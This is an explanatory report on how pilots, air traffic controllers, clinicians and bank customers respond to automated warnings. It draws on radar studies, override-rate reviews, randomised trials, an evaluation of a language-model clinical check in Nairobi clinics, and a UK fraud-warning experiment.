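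Lack of time does not explain the low compliance well. Method B already allows for reaction time and acceleration, and compliance did not improve as the advisory went on. By Method B, crews were following 30% of climb advisories at eight seconds and 21% of those still active at 12. Few crews changed their response in between. In 41 cases, the crew had not responded to a climb or descend advisory at eight seconds and the advisory was still active four seconds later. By then, 36 of those crews had still not responded, one had begun a weak response and four had moved the wrong way. A slow crew would have started to respond by then, so most of these crews had probably either decided not to follow the advisory or failed to take it in.

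Crews flying level followed advisories much less often than crews already climbing or descending. Of 38 crews in level flight who received a climb or descend advisory, two (5%) followed it by Method B and 24 (63%) made no response. Among the 232 crews already climbing or descending, 36% followed the advisory and 17% made no response. Crews in level flight may hesitate because they have to leave the altitude the controller assigned.

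Pilots may also disregard an advisory because they can see the other aircraft, but this does not appear to be the main reason. Seeing the other aircraft is easier at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly, so compliance should have improved with height. Instead, by Method A, crews followed 27% of climb and descend advisories below 10,000 feet and only 16% above 29,000 feet, where most responses were too weak. Opposite responses were more common at low altitude, with 24 of 107 below 10,000 feet and two of 68 above 29,000. That would fit pilots who continued an approach with the other aircraft in sight.

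Ignoring these advisories appears dangerous, although the evidence is thin. Michalski and Drozdowski examined encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. By Method B, the seven crews who followed a climb or descend advisory passed the other aircraft with about 460 feet of vertical separation on average. The 26 who did not respond averaged about 280 feet, and one of them had 24 feet.

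Level-off advisories did not show this pattern. Among climbing aircraft told to level off, those that Method A scored as doing the opposite passed farther from the other aircraft (872 feet on average) than those that followed the advisory (615 feet). There were few cases, but many of the crews scored as opposite probably climbed on to their assigned level and stopped there, 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. The response rate counts them as the same kind of failure as the crew that passed within 24 feet.

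### What pilots say they did

Pilots report far fewer failures to follow advisories than radar data show. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study included an online survey, supported by IATA, that received 3,800 responses. Of the pilots who responded, 1,387 had experienced an advisory in the previous five years. The 1,321 who said how many had received at least 2,048 in total. In the survey, 194 pilots reported at least one advisory that they could not follow or had not followed precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that crews had not followed about 229 advisories, or 11%.

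Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 35%. The lowest came from keyword searches of incident databases, which find a failure only if someone reported it using those keywords.

| Record | What counts as not following | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, European reports | A matching key word | 1% |
| IATA, worldwide reports | A matching key word | 4% |
| Pilot survey, 2017 | The pilot recalls not following the advisory, or not precisely | About 11% |
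| Data from 2011, en-route airspace | Wrong vertical speed, no reaction or opposite reaction | 35% |
| Radar study, Method B at 8 seconds | Weak, absent, opposite or excessive response | 45% |
| Radar study, Method A at 8 seconds | Required vertical speed not reached, or exceeded | 62% |

Most of the gap between the survey and the radar study comes from weak responses. In the survey, 35% of the pilots who described what they did when they did not follow an advisory said they had manoeuvred less than required. Applying that share to the estimated 11% of advisories that were not followed gives weak responses to about 4% of all advisories, compared with 31% by Method B in the radar study. A pilot who starts to climb as instructed may well remember following the advisory, even if the climb was too gentle.

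The survey and the radar study are closer on how often pilots failed to manoeuvre or went the wrong way. In the survey, about half the pilots with an unfollowed advisory said they had done one or the other, which is about 6% of all advisories. The radar study found 10% by Method B. The survey probably understates the problem because it relied on volunteers, some of whom were describing breaches of their airline's rules. Many also abandoned the survey before the end.

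The survey also recorded why pilots had not followed an advisory, which the radar study could not do. Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason, 59 (45%) said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 20 said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 said they were too close to the ground. Only six said they did not trust TCAS, and five said the controller had told them to do something else. EUROCONTROL judged that 38% of the reasons might be legitimate. Seeing the other aircraft accounted for 73% of the remaining 81 cases.

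Under international rules, pilots may not disregard an advisory just because they can see an aircraft, since they may be looking at the wrong one or misjudge where it is going. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a regional jet on approach received an advisory to climb because of an ultralight. The pilot saw an aircraft, judged it was already above him, and descended, but the ultralight was 200 feet below. The two passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

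In another incident, the pilot may have had good reason to disregard the advisory. A regional jet abandoned its landing because an airliner was still taking off from the runway ahead. The jet levelled off at 1,800 feet, and the airliner climbed towards it from below. The jet's crew received a TCAS advisory to descend. The pilot could see the airliner and feared that a descent would bring him too close to the ground, so he kept turning away and passed half a nautical mile behind it. Radar data would show both this pilot and the one in the previous incident failing to follow an advisory.

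### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

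The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that their TCAS advisory was to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The controller did not know about either advisory and repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided less than 40 seconds after the first advisories, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the advisory but obeyed the air traffic controller instead. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear guidance on which instruction took priority. Neither alert fatigue nor the cry-wolf effect explains their choice. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, but this did not protect them because the Tupolev was also descending.

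The TCAS software then in use, version 7.0, also would not reverse an advisory if both aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, according to EUROCONTROL. This could happen when one crew followed its advisory and the other followed a controller. Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not complying and reverses the advisory for the other.

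Crews can still receive conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller. In another incident described by EUROCONTROL, a business jet was climbing as TCAS had instructed when a controller told its crew to descend. The crew followed the controller's instruction without mentioning the TCAS advisory to climb, which stayed on for another 23 seconds. The jet passed an Airbus A319 with 50 feet of vertical separation and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. If an autopilot mode had been flying the advisory, the crew would have had to disconnect the autopilot to follow the controller.

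### Controllers and their alerts

Controllers also receive automated alerts. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft may come too close to each other, and a minimum safe altitude warning signals that an aircraft may be too close to the ground. A 2007 FAA study examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from US control facilities. En-route facilities handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities handle them near airports.

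| Facility | Conflict alerts without a response | Altitude warnings without a response |
|---|---|---|
| En route | 62% | 91% |
| Terminal | 44% | 61% |

Although these rates look worse than those for pilots, none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft the required distance apart. When controllers did respond, they had usually seen the problem developing and issued an instruction before the alert appeared.

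A response rate based only on what controllers do after an alert will count the most attentive controllers as unresponsive. It would also leave out the main benefit of their experience, which is that they do not need the alert.

The absence of errors does not prove that ignoring alerts is safe, though it is reassuring. Whatever the mix of facilities, the percentages imply at least 375 unanswered alerts. With no errors in 375 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, or one in 125, which would be far too high for an event that could end in a collision.

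In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) directly tested for a cry-wolf effect, in which controllers who see more false alerts respond less well to true ones. They analysed aircraft tracks surrounding about 495 conflict alerts at US en-route centres and judged 45% of the alerts false. (A conference version gives slightly different counts.) The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across centres, so they could compare how controllers responded at centres with different false-alert rates.

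Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. As in the FAA study, controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

A falling response rate can look like alert fatigue even when controllers are judging every alert correctly. If they respond to every true alert and ignore every false one, they will respond to 72% of alerts at a centre where 28% are false, but only 42% at a centre where 58% are false.

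The result also limits how far laboratory findings on the cry-wolf effect apply to skilled operators. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, false alarms slowed down students who could barely read their gauge. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and can judge many conflicts for themselves, which seems to protect them from the effect of a poor alarm. However, the controller study compared existing centres and did not experimentally vary the false-alert rate, so differences in traffic or local practice could have hidden a small cry-wolf effect.

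### Why radar cannot explain a missing response

If an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to descend but holds its altitude for 12 seconds, the radar track does not show why. The crew may have seen the other aircraft, followed a controller's instruction to stay level, been dealing with a more urgent warning, misunderstood the display or frozen. Michalski and Drozdowski say that the reasons for non-compliance need separate research.

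The remedy depends on why a crew did not follow an advisory. More training might help a crew who trusted their eyes too much, but would do little for one whose advisory ended before they could act. A crew who were obeying a more urgent warning need no correction.

The pilot survey cannot fill this gap, because it was anonymous and nobody can match its answers to particular flights on radar. Controllers' records are similarly limited, because they show that a controller issued no instruction after an alert, but not whether she judged the alert false or never noticed it.

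Flight recorders hold much more detail about what happened on board, and airlines regularly use them to check how their crews respond to advisories. An airline could also ask the crew for their reasons soon afterwards. But Drozdowski and Michalski say airlines typically do not share the results. The public record therefore shows how often crews across Europe don't respond to advisories as they should, but not why.

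## Do clinicians act on alerts they can dismiss?

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they can dismiss. Recent reviews put the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 80% to 90%, although individual studies range from about 55% to 98%. Many of these overrides are justified, but others put patients at risk. Hospital records are more informative than radar data because doctors often give a reason for overriding an alert and researchers can check what later happened to the patient. Trials that randomly assigned patients to care with or without an alert have had mixed results.

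### From order to log

Suppose a doctor orders cefalexin, an antibiotic, for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The prescribing software checks the order against the patient's allergies, current drugs, age and test results. In the US, a few vendors supply most of the rules for these checks. One rule links cefalexin to penicillin because they are chemically related, so the software shows an alert about the allergy. The doctor overrides it and selects the reason "Patient took previously without allergic reaction".

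The log typically stores the rule, the order, the time, and the doctor's choice and reason, but not whether the doctor read the alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the recorded reasons describe the alert as inaccurate. In others, the doctor leaves the problem to a colleague, who often cannot see what the doctor entered.

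Some alerts appear because they are poorly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder for hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. The reminder also appeared when an outpatient doctor merely opened the patient's record. An alert about suicide risk appeared whenever the patient's list of past problems included depression, even if the patient was in hospital for something else.

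Clinicians see alerts far more often than pilots do. In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, 10.5% of medication orders set off an alert. At that rate, a doctor who places 50 orders in a shift would see about five alerts.

### How often clinicians override

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in the individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review appeared as a preprint, before peer review. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), combined 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90%. Its I², the share of the variation between studies that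 chance cannot explain, was 100%.

Studies of alert overrides differ so much that their average depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, lists 34 studies, 29 of which report an override rate. Those 29 rates average 81%. Pooling the alerts gives 90%, because about three-quarters of the four million alerts came from the study by Wright and colleagues, where clinicians at ten US sites overrode 91% of the alerts they received. Neither average is a good forecast for any particular hospital.

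Part of the spread in override rates comes from how researchers count. Two of the listed studies each cover 24,849 alerts over 36 months at two Massachusetts sites, so they almost certainly describe the same alerts, yet one reports an override rate of 60% and the other 55%. Hospitals also use different vendors, display alerts differently and disagree about which interactions should trigger one. Half the studies collected data for less than a year, and the shortest lasted four days.

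Clinicians in different specialties can override the same kind of alert at very different rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about ibuprofen and related painkillers. The alerts concerned patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts, family and internal medicine clinicians 52%, and rheumatologists 57%.

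The patient's history accounts for much of this variation. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken a drug of this kind before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, when the patient had not. If they had stopped reading the alerts, there would not be such a gap. They evidently knew something about the patient, or at least assumed that a drug the patient had already taken was safe to repeat. That assumption is a weaker reason to override an alert, since a patient can tolerate a painkiller for a week and still come to harm after months of use.

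### Which overrides are justified

Karen Nanji and colleagues examined a broader range of alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians placed about two million medication orders and received 157,483 alerts, roughly one for every 13 orders. They overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%), according to the trade publication HealthExec. Nanji and colleagues checked a sample of the overrides against written criteria and judged 53% of the sample appropriate.

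*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reproduces figures showing that the results differ sharply by type of alert.

| What the alert is about | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85.0% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
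| Patient's allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Two interacting classes of drug | 69.7% | 69% |
| Two interacting drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| A drug interacting with a class of drugs | 24.4% | 88% |

Clinicians overrode 78 of every 100 kidney alerts and 77 of every 100 allergy alerts, but about 69 of the kidney overrides were inappropriate, compared with only about six of the allergy overrides. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would treat these two types as equally troublesome. It would also rank duplicate-drug alerts as far more successful than allergy alerts, although both led to five or six inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts.

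Doctors override allergy alerts so often partly because the records behind them are crude. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, which discusses earlier research by Topaz and colleagues, notes that many allergy alerts concern mild reactions or only a probable match between drugs. The doctor who ordered cefalexin for a patient who had taken it safely before overrode an alert of this kind. Kidney alerts more often call for a specific change, such as a lower dose, and a doctor who dismisses one without making the change leaves the problem uncorrected.

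Judgements of drug-interaction alerts vary much more between studies. Reviewers in this outpatient study judged 12% of the overrides appropriate. Slight and colleagues, an overlapping team, studied outpatient alerts from the same three years and found 68% appropriate. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found 62% in a later study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Doctors' skill is unlikely to vary that much between studies by the same researchers. The choice of cases and the criteria for an acceptable override probably explain more of the difference.

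High agreement between reviewers does not solve this problem. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies they reviewed, yet the share of interaction overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the same body of research. Two pharmacists who apply the same checklist will mostly agree, but a team at another hospital with a different checklist may still reach the opposite verdict.

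This research group's findings on kidney alerts are more consistent. In the inpatient study, reviewers judged only 2.2% of kidney alert overrides appropriate, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, compared with about 60% of all overrides. But two studies in intensive care units, both included in the review by Poly and colleagues, found that 27% and 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate.

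### Why an override rate does not measure harm

An inappropriate override does not always harm the patient. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, better decisions could have prevented at most about five events per 100 inappropriate overrides. But the groups may have differed, because very ill patients take more drugs and have more adverse events whatever their doctors do.

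Few researchers check whether patients were injured. In a review by Poly and colleagues, five of 23 studies did, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. In the newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, only five of 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. Researchers need to search medical records at length to establish that a particular combination of drugs injured a patient, whereas they can calculate an override rate from a log in minutes.

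An alert can also do a lot of good even if doctors override nearly all of its warnings. Suppose an alert appears on 1,000 orders, 20 of which would injure someone, and doctors cancel 100 of the orders because of it. The override rate is 90% regardless of which orders they cancel. If the 100 include all 20 harmful orders, the alert has prevented every injury it could have. If all 100 were harmless, it has prevented none, and some patients have gone without a drug they needed.

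Managers who aim for a lower override rate may remove the wrong alerts. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, switching off kidney alerts would have lowered the overall override rate, because clinicians overrode them more often than average. It would also have removed warnings that clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss.

### What counts as alert fatigue

Hospital researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but they rarely define it precisely enough to detect it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched for systematic reviews of alerts that clinicians were free to ignore. They found 22, and only one stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Only three of the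 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

The lack of a definition matters because misjudging why clinicians override alerts leads to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues point to the outpatient results of Nanji and colleagues, in which override rates ranged from 24% to 85% depending on the type of alert. If clinicians had been too worn out to tell alerts apart, they would have overridden every type at a similar rate. They may instead have underestimated how serious drug interactions were. In that case a hospital should make the danger clearer, and cutting the number of interaction alerts might only remove some that patients needed. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, since tired clinicians may still take one kind of alert more seriously than another.

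Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall from an earlier baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. They count justified overrides as appropriate responses. They stress that nobody has yet tested the measure. Researchers could start by checking whether such falls occur where clinicians receive more alerts, or where they report overload or distrust.

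A hypothetical clinic shows why this measure is better than an override rate, and where it could still mislead. In January, its doctors see 100 alerts, 20 of them relevant. They act on 16 of the relevant alerts and override the other 84 alerts. By December, new rules have added 100 irrelevant alerts a month.

| | Override rate | Appropriate responses to all alerts | Appropriate responses to relevant alerts |
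|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84% | 96% | 80% |
| December, doctors act on 16 relevant alerts | 92% | 98% | 80% |
| December, doctors act on 8 relevant alerts | 96% | 94% | 40% |

If the doctors are as careful in December as they were in January, the override rate still rises by eight points, while the rate of appropriate responses correctly shows no decline. But if they now miss 12 relevant alerts a month instead of four, the rate of appropriate responses falls by only two points, because most alerts are irrelevant, as in the Seoul study. To detect the change, a hospital would have to track the relevant alerts separately.

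It is also hard to find a baseline, because most hospitals have shown alerts for years and their doctors may have lost interest long before anyone began to measure. A newly introduced alert would provide a better one. The painkiller alerts come close, because the record covers five years. Their number grew from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but the override rate was 40% in both years and never higher in between. This is evidence against growing fatigue with that particular alert, although the figures do not include how many other alerts the clinicians saw. Topaz and colleagues found that the override rate for allergy alerts rose over time, which either fatigue or a growing number of weak matches could explain.

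Controlled trials have added little evidence on this question. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials of software that advises clinicians. About 15% of the trials that used alerts measured alert fatigue in any way. Only six of the 106 reported whether the hospital already had other such tools, so readers usually cannot tell how many other alerts the clinicians were receiving.

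Clinicians' accounts reveal causes that alert counts do not capture. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) brings together nine studies of general practitioners' attitudes. The GPs valued reminders as a safety net, and some doubted themselves after ignoring one. They also complained that reminders were too numerous, interrupted conversations with patients and took more time than a short consultation allowed. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting a request to update the resuscitation plan, which was relevant to the patient but badly timed. Another participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them, so a lack of fatigue does not show that alerts work well.

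### Whether alerts improve patients' health

Alerts often change what doctors prescribe, despite the high override rates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found an improvement in prescribing. Randomised trials, which are the stronger design, found a benefit less often. Eight of 13 did, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or followed it over time. Hospitals often train their staff when they introduce an alert, so some of the improvement seen over time may be due to the training.

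There is much less evidence about patient outcomes. Eleven of the 69 studies measured them, and seven of those found a benefit. One of the seven was a randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units, where drug interaction alerts reduced high-risk combinations and shortened patients' stays. The other results include a trial that ended early after its alert, which was almost a hard stop, delayed treatment.

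A plausible alert can fail, as a trial in acute kidney injury showed. Doctors can detect this sudden loss of kidney function from a blood test, but they often notice it late. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to an alert or to usual care. When a clinician opened the record of a patient in the alert group, a window appeared with suggested orders. The researchers then counted the patients whose injury worsened, who needed dialysis or who died within 14 days.

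The alert made no measurable difference overall. One of these outcomes occurred in 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group. Clinicians did change some of their care in response to the alert, but those changes did not improve the outcomes that the trial measured.

Among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of those in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those who received usual care. If the alert had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in 1,000. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but making several comparisons raises the chance that at least one result is misleading. The recorded changes in care did not explain the higher death rate, so its cause is not established. The finding is still a serious warning sign, and it undermines the common assumption that an alert doctors may dismiss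 can at worst waste their time.

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts on acute kidney injury outcomes* (2023), a later trial by Wilson and colleagues, tested a more specific alert that named drugs that might be harming the patient's kidneys. Among about 5,000 patients, clinicians stopped such a drug within a day for 61% of the alert group and 56% of the usual-care group. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 25.3% in the usual-care group, a difference that chance could explain. Because clinicians stopped such a drug for more than half the usual-care patients anyway, even a perfect response to the alert could have changed treatment for fewer than half.

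### Prompt and late responses to sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems better suited to an alert because early antibiotics can save lives. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) evaluated TREWS, a machine-learning system, in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

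Patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were when the alert appeared, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) than among patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The patients whose alerts were confirmed also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

Patients with a prompt response survived more often than patients with a late one, but this does not show that the alert saved them, because all 6,877 patients had an alert. Clinicians may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and those cases may also be easier to treat. On a quiet ward with enough nurses, staff could both confirm the alert sooner and give better care. Some clinicians may already have suspected sepsis and would have acted just as quickly without the alert.

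Such differences can make an alert look beneficial even if it does nothing. Imagine 500 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 12% die, and 500 with confusing symptoms, of whom 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Among the 600 patients with a prompt confirmation, 88 die (14.7%). Among the other 400, 72 die (18.0%). The gap is 3.3 points, as large as the one in the TREWS study, although the alert saved nobody. Statistical adjustment would remove the gap only if the records showed which cases were confusing.

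A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing patients whose clinicians could see an alert with patients whose clinicians could not. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced a sepsis alert to 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. This makes it more believable that a sepsis alert can save lives, but it does not show how much TREWS contributed at the American hospitals.

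### A language-model check in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test a warning system built on a language model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and looks for mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis or treatment. It shows green when it finds no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may choose to open, and red for a potentially serious problem. The clinician has to look at a red warning before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

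The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians could see the tool's verdicts. For the others it ran in shadow mode, with its verdicts hidden, so the researchers knew when it would have shown a red warning. Clinicians sometimes correct a mistake without help, and without this comparison group the researchers would have counted those corrections as responses to the warning. Most of the override studies have this problem.

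At first, showing the warnings made little difference. Clinicians who saw them ended roughly 35% to 40% of visits with a red verdict still in place, about the same share as clinicians who didn't see them. Penda then began what the researchers call active deployment, in which experienced colleagues explained the tool to other clinicians, and managers tracked each person's use and recognised those who used it well. The share of visits that ended in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed near 40% in the comparison group. Because the warnings had been visible throughout, the improvement depended on these added measures.

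Clinicians can clear a red warning by rewriting a note, so a cleared warning is weak evidence of better care. Independent doctors therefore reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who could see the tool. These are relative reductions, and they reflect the combined effect of the tool and its active deployment. The reviewers worked from the clinicians' notes, so better record-keeping could account for part of the improvement.

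Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a study of this size could easily miss a real benefit. Staff of Penda and OpenAI took part in the research, and both organisations had an interest in a good result.

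## Do fraud warnings change what customers and analysts do?

Fraud warnings can change what customers do, but the options they offer seem to matter more than their wording. In a UK experiment with almost 9,000 people, a message about losing money had little effect, while prominent options to cancel or postpone cut fraudulent payments by more than half. These options also put people off genuine payments. Records from web browsers are more encouraging, showing that most people turn back at warnings that are nearly always right.

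A bank's fraud check can warn two operators, the customer and the fraud analyst. The customer sees a message before she sends the money. The analyst, a bank employee, works through a queue of flagged payments and decides whether to release or stop each one. The customer knows much more than the analyst about the payment, including why she is making it, but unlike the analyst, she may be under a fraudster's influence.

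### When the fraudster explains the warning

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money herself. He might advertise a laptop that doesn't exist, or pose as her bank and tell her to move her savings to a "safe account". The bank sees its own customer making a transfer. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) puts losses at around £0.5 billion a year, from more than 180,000 victims.

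Fraudsters often know which warning the customer will see. *The Psychology of Scams*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on interviews with 20 victims in 2022. One of them, Ruth, lost £9,000 to a caller who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. He told her which screen would appear next and what to press, and when the fraud warning came up, he talked her into continuing.

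Another caller told Aliyah, aged 19, that a warning would appear and that he would remove it for her next instalment. Her bank did not repeat the warning for someone she had already paid, so it disappeared as he had promised. The warning made his story more convincing, because she took its disappearance as a sign that he controlled her account.

Fraudsters can study a bank's warnings and adapt their stories to them, so a warning that works when it is new could lose its effect as fraudsters learn to explain it away. Pilots responding to a collision warning don't face an opponent like this. At Überlingen, the controller contradicted the collision-avoidance system by mistake.

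Which? interviewed only people who had lost money. This excluded customers who heeded a warning and kept their savings, so the interviews cannot show how often warnings work.

### Eight versions of a banking app

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an online experiment that compared warnings by showing UK adults different screens for the same fraud. Of the 15,888 people recruited, 8,958 completed it. Each participant used a mock banking app to make or cancel three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random, was a fraud and contained clues such as awkward wording.

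The control version of the app copied the warnings that banks already used. The researchers added three features in every combination, which made eight versions in all. With risk-based targeting, the app asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when the payment looked suspicious. A loss message stressed how much money the customer could lose. Extra buttons let the customer cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

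| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 22% | 57% |
| Loss message | 18% | 51% |
| Extra buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Loss message and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based targeting | 23% | 65% |
| Targeting and loss message | 22% | 67% |
| Targeting and buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Targeting, loss message and buttons | 6% | 49% |

The buttons had by far the largest effect on fraud. Akesson and colleagues suggest that a clear exit helps customers who distrust the fraudster but feel unable to stop, and that a delay removes the deadline he relies on. Targeting did not reduce fraud by itself, but people completed more genuine payments, probably because they saw fewer redundant warnings. Half the participants with targeting had a less accurate version that also flagged some genuine payments. They were no more likely to pay the fraudster, but were about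 three percentage points less likely to complete a genuine payment.

Akesson and colleagues favour the version with targeting and buttons because it cut fraudulent payments by 81% and genuine ones by only 12%. These percentages make the trade-off look better than it was, because each participant had two genuine payments and one fraudulent one. Participants earned half the value of each genuine payment they made, and lost the full value if they paid the fraudster or cancelled a genuine payment. If every payment had been for £1,000, this version would have saved the average participant about £184 on fraud but cost her about £212 on genuine payments, compared with the control. Targeting with a loss message would have left her almost £300 better off, although it stopped no fraud.

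Real customers may lose very little by cancelling a genuine payment, because they can often make it the next day. But fraud is much rarer in practice than one payment in three. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and customers changed their behaviour by the same amounts, the version with targeting and buttons would stop about 380 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers had told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, which may have made them unusually ready to cancel.

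The researchers also varied whether the fraud came first, second or third. With the control app, 27% of people paid the fraudster when the fraud came first and 18% when it came third. The loss message no longer had a significant effect by the third payment, which Akesson and colleagues interpret as desensitisation. People may also have grown more careful by then whatever the app told them, leaving fewer mistakes for the message to prevent. The buttons remained effective, and with targeting and buttons only 1% of people paid a fraudster who came third. However, three payments in one sitting are weak evidence of how customers would respond to a button they had seen every week for a year.

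The type of scam mattered too. Adding the loss message to the control app had no measurable effect on responses to the fake tax bill, perhaps because people feared legal trouble more than losing the money. When the message was combined with targeting, the rate of fraudulent laptop purchases was eight percentage points higher than the control's 33%. That may be a chance result among many comparisons, but it is a reason to test warnings on each type of scam separately.

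Nobody phoned the participants to talk them past the warnings, and £1,000 in the experiment was worth only £1 in real money. The buttons may be less effective for someone like Ruth, who believed that cancelling would leave her savings exposed. The experiment is better evidence about purchase scams, where the buyer is often alone when she pays.

### What customers say about warnings

Newspapers and vendors often quote the claim that most customers skip fraud warnings. One source is a poll of 2,000 UK adults commissioned by Tunic Pay, which sells fraud detection to banks. In the press release, which Finextra published as *Banks’ scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, 33% of respondents said they read their bank's warnings before paying. Tunic Pay's co-founder concluded that two in three people "aren't paying attention" and that the system is broken.

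The poll cannot support that conclusion because it measured only what people say about reading warnings, not whether they heed them. A customer may reasonably skip the warning when she pays the same landlord every month, but still stop at one when she pays a stranger. Tunic Pay also had a commercial interest in showing that warnings fail.

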